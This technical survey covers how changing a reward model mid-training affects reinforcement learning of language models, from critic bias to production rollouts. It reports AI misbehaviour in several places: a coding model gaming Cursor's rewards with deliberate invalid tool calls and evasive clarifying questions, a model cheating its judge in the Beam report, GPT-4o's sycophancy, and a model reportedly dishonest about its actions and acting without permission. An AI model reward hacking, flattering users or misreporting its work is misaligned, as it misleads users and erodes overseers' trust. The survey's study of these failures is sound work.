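$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

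Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V$ is the critic's prediction, $\gamma$ is a discount that language-model training usually sets to 1, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus $V(s_t)$, so the gradient is unbiased with any critic. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the later predictions remain in the sum. Because they depend on the token chosen at step $t$, they are not a baseline, and an inaccurate critic biases the update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples reduce noise but not bias.

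When the only reward is a score at the end of the response, that score enters the advantage of a token $k$ positions earlier with weight $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and $k = 60$ the weight is 0.046, so the token's advantage comes mostly from the old critic's predictions. Training therefore keeps pushing the early part of a long response towards what the old scorer rewarded until the critic adapts to the new one. Even adding a constant $c$ to every score causes bias, because a token that ends the response gains $c$ in advantage, while one followed by 20 more tokens gains only $0.36c$. A more generous scorer thus pushes the policy towards stopping early, and a harsher one towards writing more.

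A bad critic can ruin a language-model run. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) initialized the critic from a reward model, which gave low scores to unfinished text. This inflated the advantages of early tokens, and the policy's answers became shorter and did worse on the AIME, a mathematics competition. Training the critic beforehand and using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. The cause was the critic's initialization, not a change of scorer, but it affected the policy through the same bootstrapped advantages. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can keep a smaller $\lambda$ with any critic without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline and leaves the critic's later predictions in place, so the condition from Schulman and colleagues still applies.

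*T1* (2026), a report on training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal, gives an idea of how long a critic takes to recover. It tracks explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the outcomes. A negative value means the critic adds noise instead of removing it. An untrained critic started at −33.6 and was below zero for 30 of 58 logged steps. In another run, the team took a critic trained on pass-or-fail tasks and used it with a reward that counts passed tests. After two recalibration rollouts, its explained variance never went negative, and it levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The runs also differed in their tasks and starting policies, so the warm-up may not explain the whole gap. Both runs used $\lambda = 1$, where critic errors cause noise but no bias.

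Adding a constant to every error doesn't change the variance of the errors, so a critic that predicts 5 points too low for every response can still have a perfect explained variance. After a switch, the average error therefore has to be checked separately.

### Normalisers, cut-offs and stopping rules

Many pipelines normalise each score by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. If each batch contributes 1% to these statistics, the old average keeps half its weight after 69 batches and a tenth after 229. The jump between versions also inflates the standard deviation, so a pure offset temporarily changes the scale of the normalised scores. Suppose both versions' scores have a standard deviation of 1, but the new mean is 10 points higher. When old and new scores have equal weight, the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. Normalising then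 shrinks real differences between responses to about a fifth of their usual size, which has the same effect on the target as a KL penalty about five times as strong.

Developers reset a normaliser by scoring a batch of current responses with the new version and replacing both statistics before the next update. Arithmetic supports this practice more than experiments do. *T1* avoids running statistics by dividing the number of passed tests by 20, a constant chosen from the distribution of tests across its tasks. According to *T1*, dividing by the highest count in each batch would have changed the reward scale from step to step and given the critic an inconsistent target.

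Rejection sampling has a similar problem if it accepts every response above a fixed score. If the old scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a cut-off of 1.28 accepts the best 10%. With the same cut-off, a new version that adds 0.5 to every score would raise that share to 22%, and one that doubles every score would raise it to 26%, although neither changes the ranking. Picking the best response to each prompt, as the Llama 2 team did, avoids this as long as one version scores all the candidates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later production loop for social chat models, which rebuilds its rejection-sampling dataset from recent user traffic with each model update, so old acceptance decisions don't carry over.

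Early-stopping rules often end a run when the average score has not beaten its record for some number of evaluations. If a new reward model version scores responses 2 points lower, later checkpoints can fail to beat the old record, and the rule ends a healthy run. Automatic selection of the best checkpoint favours whatever came after the switch if the new version scores 2 points higher, because nearly every new checkpoint then sets a record. Rescoring saved responses from the record-holding checkpoint with the new version and restarting the count fixes both problems. A rule based on the slope of recent scores is less sensitive to offsets, but it ignores them only when all the scores in its window come from the same version. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) uses a slope rule to move simulated robots to a fuller reward once the fitted slope of the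 recent base reward is close to zero, because fixed reward thresholds needed tuning for each task.

### Groups scored by two versions

GRPO has no critic and usually no running statistics. It measures each score against the mean and spread of its group, so a new reward-model version's offset and scale cancel only if that version scores the whole group. The table shows what happens when a different version scores the last two responses in a group whose second and fourth responses are good.

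| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Score, last two raised by 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score, last two raised by 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Advantage | −1.26 | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

With an offset of 1 between reward-model versions, a bad response ties with a good one and neither affects the policy. With an offset of 3, training makes the bad third response more likely and the good second response less likely, and the difference between versions accounts for 90% of the reward variance in the group.

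Mixed groups can arise when training is asynchronous, meaning that the policy keeps generating responses while the optimiser updates its weights. In the main reinforcement-learning run described in the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median rollout (one complete attempt at a task) took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. The team also revised its judge's rubrics during the run as the model found new ways to cheat. Any rollout the judge flags gets a correctness score of zero. If a pipeline like this scored each rollout on arrival, a rubric change could cause two rollouts with the same cheat to be scored differently, one as a success and the other as a failure.

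Asynchronous systems already correct for changes in the policy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes training that weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. That ratio does not include the reward, so it does not correct scores from an old scorer. *DR Tulu* (2025) combines GRPO, evolving rubrics and training that runs one step behind generation, so the timing of scoring matters at every rubric update.

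A system can keep groups consistent in two ways. The first is to drain the queue, which means the system stops issuing prompts, lets the unfinished rollouts end and scores them with the old version before switching. With rollouts as long as Beam's, this could leave hardware idle for hours. The second is to wait until a group is complete and then score all of it with one version, discarding any earlier scores. This adds little overhead when the scorer needs only the final text, as with Beam's judge, which receives only the final code patch. When the scorer needs a live environment, the system must also save the environment's final state. Both methods require logging the scorer version with each score.

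Some language-model training already updates the reward model before using it. In each iteration, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first updates its auxiliary reward model on the data that has human feedback, then scores the rest with the updated model.

### Stored rollouts and relabelling

Replay methods train on old rollouts again, which reduces the need to generate new ones but also preserves old scores. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores each rollout with its reward and lowers its priority as it ages. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park et al., 2026) discards rollouts past a certain age and favours those with large advantages. Both use age to limit training on rollouts from a policy that has since moved too far. A scorer change, however, makes every stored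 score obsolete at once, including one from a minute earlier.

The remedy usually cited is from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which collects new preferences at intervals, retrains the reward model on them, and rescores every stored experience before training continues. Rescoring significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged walking task. Freitag and colleagues store the components of the reward separately, so when the weights change they can recompute the total without rerunning any scorer.

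Relabelling is harder with GRPO because a stored rollout's advantage depends on the mean and spread of rewards in its original group, so every response in that group needs a new score. *RLEP* (2025) normalises replayed successes together with fresh responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the old group, but the replayed scores still have to come from the current reward model. The replay experiments on language models address ageing policies, so the evidence for relabelling across reward-model versions comes from robotics.

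### Warming up the critic and blending the scorers

Once stored scores and normalisers are on the new scale, developers can train the critic on the new scores before they resume training the policy. Yuan and colleagues generate responses with a frozen policy and train the critic on the final scores with $\lambda = 1$ until its loss and explained variance settle, before starting to train the policy. To adapt this to a switch, developers would freeze the current checkpoint and score its responses with the new reward model. *T1* carried over only the critic's weights, not its optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

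When the new scores are an exact rescaling of the old, $r' = ar + b$, and the reward comes only at the end, the critic doesn't need retraining, because multiplying its output by $a$ and adding $b$ corrects every prediction. Changes in the ranking do require retraining.

Language-model experiments support warm-up at the start of a run. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it finished about 9 points lower on a question-answering test. The critic and policy shared most of their layers, and the untrained critic's early updates damaged the policy. *S3AC* (2026) found that pretraining the critic on rollouts from several policies made it more accurate early on. However, the gap narrowed as training went on, and the recipes also differed in the amount of data. *Le Critique* (2026) suggests reusing pretrained critics across many runs. The case for warm-up after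 a mid-run change of scorer is extrapolated from these results.

Blending spreads the change over many steps by computing the reward as $(1-\alpha)r_{\text{old}} + \alpha r_{\text{new}}$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. With an offset of 5 and a transition of 100 steps, the critic has to adjust by 0.05 per step. The pipeline must run both scorers throughout the transition, and their scales must match. If the new scores have ten times the spread of the old, the new scorer has 53% of the effective weight at $\alpha = 0.1$. Each value of $\alpha$ is also a separate scorer version, so blending in an asynchronous run can create mixed groups until the transition ends.

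Freitag and colleagues compared instant, linear and cosine transitions on simulated robots. They expected that a sudden switch might work because their new reward included the old one, which may not be true of a replacement reward model. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, tried to soften a switch under PPO by using the old critic to shape the new reward. On a simulated robot task, the plain switch had a peak success measure of 0.389 and a final one of 0.163, averaged over eight seeds. With shaping, these were 0.314 and 0.036. Results varied widely between seeds, but smoothing with the old critic's predictions can evidently do worse than an abrupt switch.

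### Do policy-gradient methods tolerate changing rewards better?

Christiano and colleagues expected policy-gradient methods to cope with a changing reward because these methods had already worked on such problems. Another reason to expect this is that value-based methods choose actions using learned estimates of future reward, which keep directing behaviour towards the old target after a scorer change. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a failure of this kind, in which a language model kept changing the weights of a value-based learner's shaping reward faster than the value estimates could follow. The shaping reward was only about 5% of the size of the base reward, so it had not simply overwhelmed the main task.

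According to *B-Pref* (2021), Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour. *PEBBLE* instead uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that reuses stored experience to train both a policy and a network that estimates future reward. Lee and colleagues describe this method as not robust to changing rewards. But with its stored experience relabelled and 1,400 preference comparisons, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. A version using PPO, an on-policy algorithm, had up to 2,100 comparisons and fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Relabelling was not the only advantage, because *PEBBLE* also used unsupervised pretraining, which helped the PPO version on two of the tasks when added to it. Still, an off-policy method with fresh labels can beat an on-policy one under a changing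 reward.

For language models, how much a switch disturbs training depends more on how much old reward information the algorithm keeps than on the algorithm's family. GRPO on fresh groups keeps almost none, apart from the optimiser's running averages of gradients. PPO keeps a critic trained on the old rewards, which can add noise to the basic gradient and, if $\lambda$ is less than 1, can also bias it. GRPO with a replay buffer is still a policy-gradient method, but it can keep training directly on the old scorer's rewards after a switch.

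## What repeated retraining of the scorer does to the policy

A continuous loop goes through a scorer switch many times, and each new scorer learns partly from responses that earlier ones encouraged. This feedback could in principle settle down. Theorists call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the responses of the policy it produces gives back the same reward model:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

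Here $D(\phi)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses after a policy has trained against the reward model with weights $\phi$, and $\ell$ is the reward model's training loss. Wolf and colleagues note that, by an existing theorem, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. RLHF generally violates this condition when the KL penalty is weak. Whether repeated retraining improves the policy is therefore an open question in theory.

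### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues took a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. At the start of each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled which was better. They then trained a proxy reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters, always from the same initial weights, and optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which had four.

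The experiments varied which comparisons trained each reward model, whether earlier reward models contributed to the score, and which weights the policy started from.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, with higher gold scores than using only the newest comparisons, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 from the supervised model. The advantage was already visible in the second round. Much of it probably came from having more data, since the pooled dataset had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Sampling from all rounds while holding the total constant did only slightly better than using the newest data alone. All three options did far better than a single round. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero.

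Combining reward models helped less than pooling. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights into a single network, brought no significant gain over using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round, as did the more cautious rule of taking the lowest score any of the models gives. Both rules require running every past reward model during policy training, whereas pooling only lengthens reward-model training.

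The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though most configurations gained little after the third and all still showed some overoptimisation. The team also standardised the two models' scores and compared their distributions, since equal averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses. The distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of responses the proxy had learned from, then diverged as the policy moved past them. Retraining therefore made the proxy reliable on a new range of responses, but with enough training the policy still moved outside that range.

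### Restarting the policy or continuing it

The most robust starting point was the original supervised model. Wolf and colleagues compared this with continuing from the latest policy and with an interpolation between the two ends of the previous round:

$$\theta_k^{\mathrm{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the policy's weights at the start and end of round $k-1$, and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's training to keep. If $\eta$ is 1, training continues from the latest policy.

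Policies that continued in this way often failed to recover from overoptimisation. After a second bad round, their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though each round used a new reward model. Runs that sampled their comparisons in the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved every time. The researchers think the difference arose because the policy's responses became less varied during prolonged training. If a policy rarely produces the responses that a better reward model would score highly, training with that model can do little to improve it.

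Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover. Interpolated policies did much better with the larger reward model, and the researchers suspect that they could match or beat restarting after more rounds. Restarting, however, throws away the previous round's optimisation and limits how far the policy can be optimised.

These experiments are a weak guide to the best settings for a large model. They used one instruction dataset, a few thousand comparisons at most, and a simulated annotator whose preferences never changed. How much combining reward models helped depended on whether those models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, so it could change again at production scale. Every round also ran to its full length. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for any policy that doesn't restart, which would leave the next round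 with a less damaged policy than in these experiments.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Some methods update the reward model during a round instead of after it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does so after every policy update, in training on mathematics problems with known answers. The policy writes 16 responses to a problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scores them using the reference answer, and GRPO updates the policy. A grading program then picks a response with a correct answer, and an assistant language model rewrites it to end in a wrong one. The reward model trains on this pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. If the program finds no correct response, or the rewriting fails, the reward model isn't trained on that problem.

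The danger in any such scheme is a runaway target, where the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the policy has started doing. *Cooper* guards against this by taking its labels from a program that training never changes. On a benchmark of mathematical answers, 345 of the 360 responses the program accepted were correct (96%). Its rejections were less reliable, as 204 of the 738 responses it rejected were also correct. The program also checks that each rewritten response is wrong, but the instruction to the assistant model to introduce an error is probably the stronger protection against mislabeling those responses.

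The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | Grading program as reward | Fixed reward model | *Cooper* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.93 | 57.48 | 38.91 | 58.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.50 | 42.19 | 24.80 | 42.69 |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's test accuracy collapsed at around step 120, just as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. Under *Cooper*, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Yet the two reward models would have looked almost the same in an acceptance test, because the fixed one had a benchmark accuracy of 89.4% and the updated one stayed at around 89.7% throughout training.

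*Cooper* beat the fixed grading program by only about half a point on both models. The results are a strong argument against keeping this learned reward model fixed, but they give little reason to replace a good grading program with a learned model. Hong and colleagues didn't test a fixed reward model trained beforehand on similar rewritten answers, so some of the benefit may come from harder training examples rather than from updating the reward model as the policy changes.

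### Using the policy's progress as a label

Open-ended tasks have no program to grade responses, so *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gets new labels for the reward model by assuming that training has improved the policy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The old and new policies then answer another set of prompts, and the reward model trains on these pairs of answers, with the new policy's answer marked as better.

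This arrangement invites a runaway target. If the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, its new answers exploit that flaw, and the next reward model learns to prefer them. Shi and colleagues take several precautions:

- They keep the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy on 2,000 fixed prompts, and stop if its win rate is below 60%.
- They discard a pair if the current reward model prefers the old answer by more than one standard deviation of its scores.
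- They restart the reward model from its original weights in each iteration, and mix in comparisons labelled by the original reward model.

All three checks rely on the reward model or its predecessors, so a flaw shared by these models could pass every check. The stopping rule worked in an extended test with four policy updates. The win rates were 63.5%, 67.3%, 65.1% and 57.7%, and the policies scored 34.7%, 41.0%, 44.9% and 40.3% on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4. The rule halted training at the fourth update, where the win rate fell below the 60% threshold and the benchmark score also dropped. But this is only one example, and the researchers set the threshold knowing the first update's win rate.

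In the main experiment, two policy updates with one reward-model update between them raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on that benchmark from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy. However, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.2% to 70.7% with the updated reward model, and slightly further with the fixed one.

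When Shi and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs from the old and new policies, its benchmark accuracy slipped. When they trained it only on comparisons labelled by the original reward model, its accuracy held up but the policy lost 6.3 points. The reward model needed the first kind of data to stay up to date and the second to avoid forgetting.

### Reweighting the original comparisons

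The reweighting method of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* needs no new labels at all. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the original responses and $\pi_i$ is the current one, the weight on each comparison is

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the best available reward model for the current policy's responses. The difficulty is how much data "enough" is. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess loss of the retrained model is at most

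$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $W$ the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ a measure of how easily this type of reward model can fit random labels. The bound grows in proportion to $W$. A response can easily become billions of times more likely during training, so with raw weights a handful of comparisons could dominate the reward model.

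The language-model experiments therefore flatten the weights heavily. Writing $p_1$ and $p_i$ for the probabilities of a pair under the two policies, they use

$$w = \left(\frac{p_i}{0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_i}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. The correction is therefore much weaker than the theory suggests, and it works mainly by reducing the influence of responses that the policy now rarely produces.

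After every 100,000 training samples, the method retrains the reward model, resets the critic and the optimiser's running averages, and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Keeping the labels the same limits how far the target drifts, as does the penalty, which keeps the policy near the responses for which the reward model was last reweighted.

On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a gold reward model. Retraining the scorer once raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy improved from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run with GRPO. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller; a Qwen model, for example, improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

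Part of this improvement came from moving the KL reference, at least in a single-seed comparison. PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, while moving the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did. No run retrained the reward model without weights, so it is unclear whether the weights matter or whether switching to another reward model trained on the same data is enough to interrupt the policy's exploitation of reward-model errors.

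### Reward models that fail to train a fresh policy

A reward model trained alongside one policy may fail to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this relearning failure. They test for it by freezing the finished reward model, training a new policy against it from random weights, and evaluating that policy with the true reward. Earlier researchers had tried the same test on Atari games, but only briefly.

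The problem arises because the reward model and the original policy learn together. Early in training, comparisons teach the reward model to tell poor behaviour from slightly better behaviour. Later comparisons cover only good behaviour. The original policy no longer needs the early distinctions, but a new policy does because it starts out behaving poorly.

In experiments with a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. More training gave the original policy higher true returns, but fresh policies trained on the resulting reward models did worse. With the longest training (8 million total steps), the comparisons came almost entirely from high-reward behaviour, whereas with 1 million steps they covered the whole range. The pattern did not appear in their simpler grid environments.

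Those grid environments exposed another cause. In one, the agent earns reward for staying inside a room, so the original policy rarely visits the area outside and the comparisons contain little information about it. A single reward network sometimes gave high scores to places outside, and some fresh policies went there and earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about as well with one network as with five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

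Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, later ran a similar check with a more encouraging result. Their method starts from a flawed reward function written by a person and learns a correction to add to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state, and $g_t$ a neural network trained on all the preferences collected so far. The training loss pushes the correction towards zero wherever the original function already ranks a pair correctly. Where the function ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse behaviour's reward over raising the better one's. Each round compares the current policy with a fixed reference policy.

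The team tested this in simulations of motorway traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns, and in a small grid world. The repaired functions reliably trained new policies from different random seeds. Longer optimisation gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The fixed reference policy may partly explain these results, since it keeps ordinary behaviour in the comparisons after the trained policy has changed. Methods that learned the whole reward from preferences were less stable, and their policies sometimes got worse with more preferences.

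None of these tests involved language models, which start from a pretrained network rather than from random behaviour, but the closest evidence for them is reassuring. Whenever Wolf and colleagues restarted from the supervised model, the reward model was used to train a policy that had not produced its newest data, and the results still improved from round to round. Shi and colleagues used their updated reward models to train a Mistral model that had played no part in the updates. Its win rate was 46.8%, against 42.0% with the original reward model. Before relying on the current reward model for a new base model, a developer can run the same test with little compute by training a small fresh policy on it.

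### When preferences really change

In the language model experiments above, the underlying preferences stayed the same and only the policy's responses changed, so old comparisons were still correct, even if less relevant. That is no longer true when users' tastes or the annotation guidelines change.

Suppose that annotators prefer a detailed answer to a short one 90% of the time for four rounds, and only 10% of the time after that. If each round contributes the same number of comparisons, the pooled data still favour the detailed answer 74% of the time after one new round. They are evenly split after four new rounds, and a reward model trained on them starts to favour the short answer only after the fifth.

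Non-stationary DPO deals with this by discounting old comparisons. The same idea applied to a reward model gives the loss

$$L_T(\phi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the round in which comparison $i$ was collected, $T$ is the current round, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the pooling that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, and with $\gamma = 0$ it uses only the newest round. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the weighted data in the example favour the detailed answer 49% of the time after one new round and 29% after two.

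Discounting older comparisons makes the reward model noisier. Five rounds weighted with $\gamma = 0.5$ carry about as much statistical information as 2.8 rounds weighted equally, and this loss has no benefit if preferences haven't changed. A single discount also gives every comparison of the same age the same weight, although a new preference for short answers doesn't make old judgements about factual errors obsolete. When developers know what changed, they can relabel the affected comparisons and keep the rest at full weight.

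Importance weights can't correct for a change in preferences. The full ratio behind them includes the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ in both the numerator and the denominator, and these terms cancel only under the method's assumption that preferences are constant. If preferences change, the correct weight depends on the new preferences, which are unknown until someone collects new labels.

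Such methods are hard to test on real data, which seldom includes when a standard changed. AIF-GEN, an open-source tool for generating synthetic preference data, supports lifelong benchmarks, which are sequences of tasks whose preferences can differ. Because experimenters set each change themselves, they can measure how fast a method adapts and how much it forgets. Real changes are likely to be more gradual and to affect some users before others.

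### How often to refresh the scorer

A frozen scorer is easiest to justify when it is a reliable grading program. In the *Cooper* experiments, such a program was never updated and came within about half a point of the best result. Freezing the scorer also keeps all the scores in a run on one scale and gives the critic time to learn.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared several intervals between retrainings and found that the longest, 100,000 samples, gave the best final score and higher quality for the same KL divergence. An interval of 10,000 did much worse, likely because the critic, which is reset at each switch, was still inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. At an interval of 25,000, the critic would be inaccurate most of the time, and at 10,000 it would never recover before the next reset. Computing time was a smaller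 concern, since two retrainings lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

The case for frequent updates is that training can fail when a learned scorer stays fixed for too long. *Cooper*'s fixed reward model had failed by about step 120, and Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies collapsed if they trained far enough. Long intervals between updates can also damage the reward model itself, as McKinney and colleagues found when prolonged training left them with comparisons of good behaviour only. When the training budget is small, shorter intervals can also be better for the policy because it benefits from the first correction sooner.

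*Cooper* can update at every step partly because each update is small and GRPO has no critic to retrain. Each switch requires much more retraining in a pipeline that uses PPO and replaces the whole reward model. The evidence there supports keeping the scorer fixed within a round, long enough for the critic to recover, and ending the round before the policy's scores from an independent evaluator start to fall. The next reward model should then learn from the pooled comparisons, with older ones given less weight only if there is reason to think preferences have changed.

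The number of useful rounds also seems to be limited when preferences don't change. Wolf and colleagues saw little improvement after the third round. With importance weighting, a fourth training stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it to only 74.9%. Both results come from small models, and the importance-weighting result comes from a single seed with no new labels. A team that collects new comparisons from a stronger policy each time may benefit from more rounds.

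## What production pipelines show when the reward changes

Companies change the rewards of deployed models under less controlled conditions than the experiments above. Real users supply much of the feedback, several changes often ship together, and few teams have the budget for the repeated runs needed to isolate the effect of one change. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own accounts, which tend to describe events in detail but only outline the reward.

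### A user-feedback reward in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the same update also changed memory and added fresher data, among other changes. The company often tests such changes separately before combining them in one model, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

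The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, much as adding a new reward component can reduce the effective weight of older ones. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers, which would have made the policy more sycophantic too.

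Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, seemed to like it. But no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also not a fully independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among their metrics, and a policy trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on them. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

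The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so the rollback doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no result for a model trained without that reward. Its tests of the individual changes don't show the reward's contribution either, because the problem may have appeared only in combination. Three changes give eight possible versions, including the old model. Testing the old model, each change alone and all three together covers five of these, but misses the three that leave out just one change. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) reports a similar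 limit in production search ranking, where one online test covers many simultaneous changes and only offline comparisons can attribute a gain to a single change.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committing to block launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B results look good. It has since cancelled a launch over such problems, though a reward change may not have caused them. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking permission.

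### Two loopholes in Cursor's rewards

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from its users' reactions within hours. Each training cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new checkpoint before deploying it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano says the signals reflect whether users were happy or sad about a response, but he does not describe the reward in detail. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the infrastructure company Fireworks, adds that a real request yields only one response, while simulated training can collect 16 or 128 responses to the same prompt. Live training therefore can't compare several responses to the same prompt, and its bad responses reach real users.

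*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two loopholes in these rewards. The first arose because Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

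Some invented numbers show why discarding broken calls encourages them. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt with a 20% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on training, as if its reward were 0. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely and shifts some of their probability to broken calls. The same incentive exists on any task where the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor's patch was to count broken calls as negative examples, which in this example lowers their reward from 0 to −1 and makes a genuine attempt the better choice.

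The second loophole involved the part of the reward that depends on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalised for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful. But the incentive to put off edits never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stabilise that rate.

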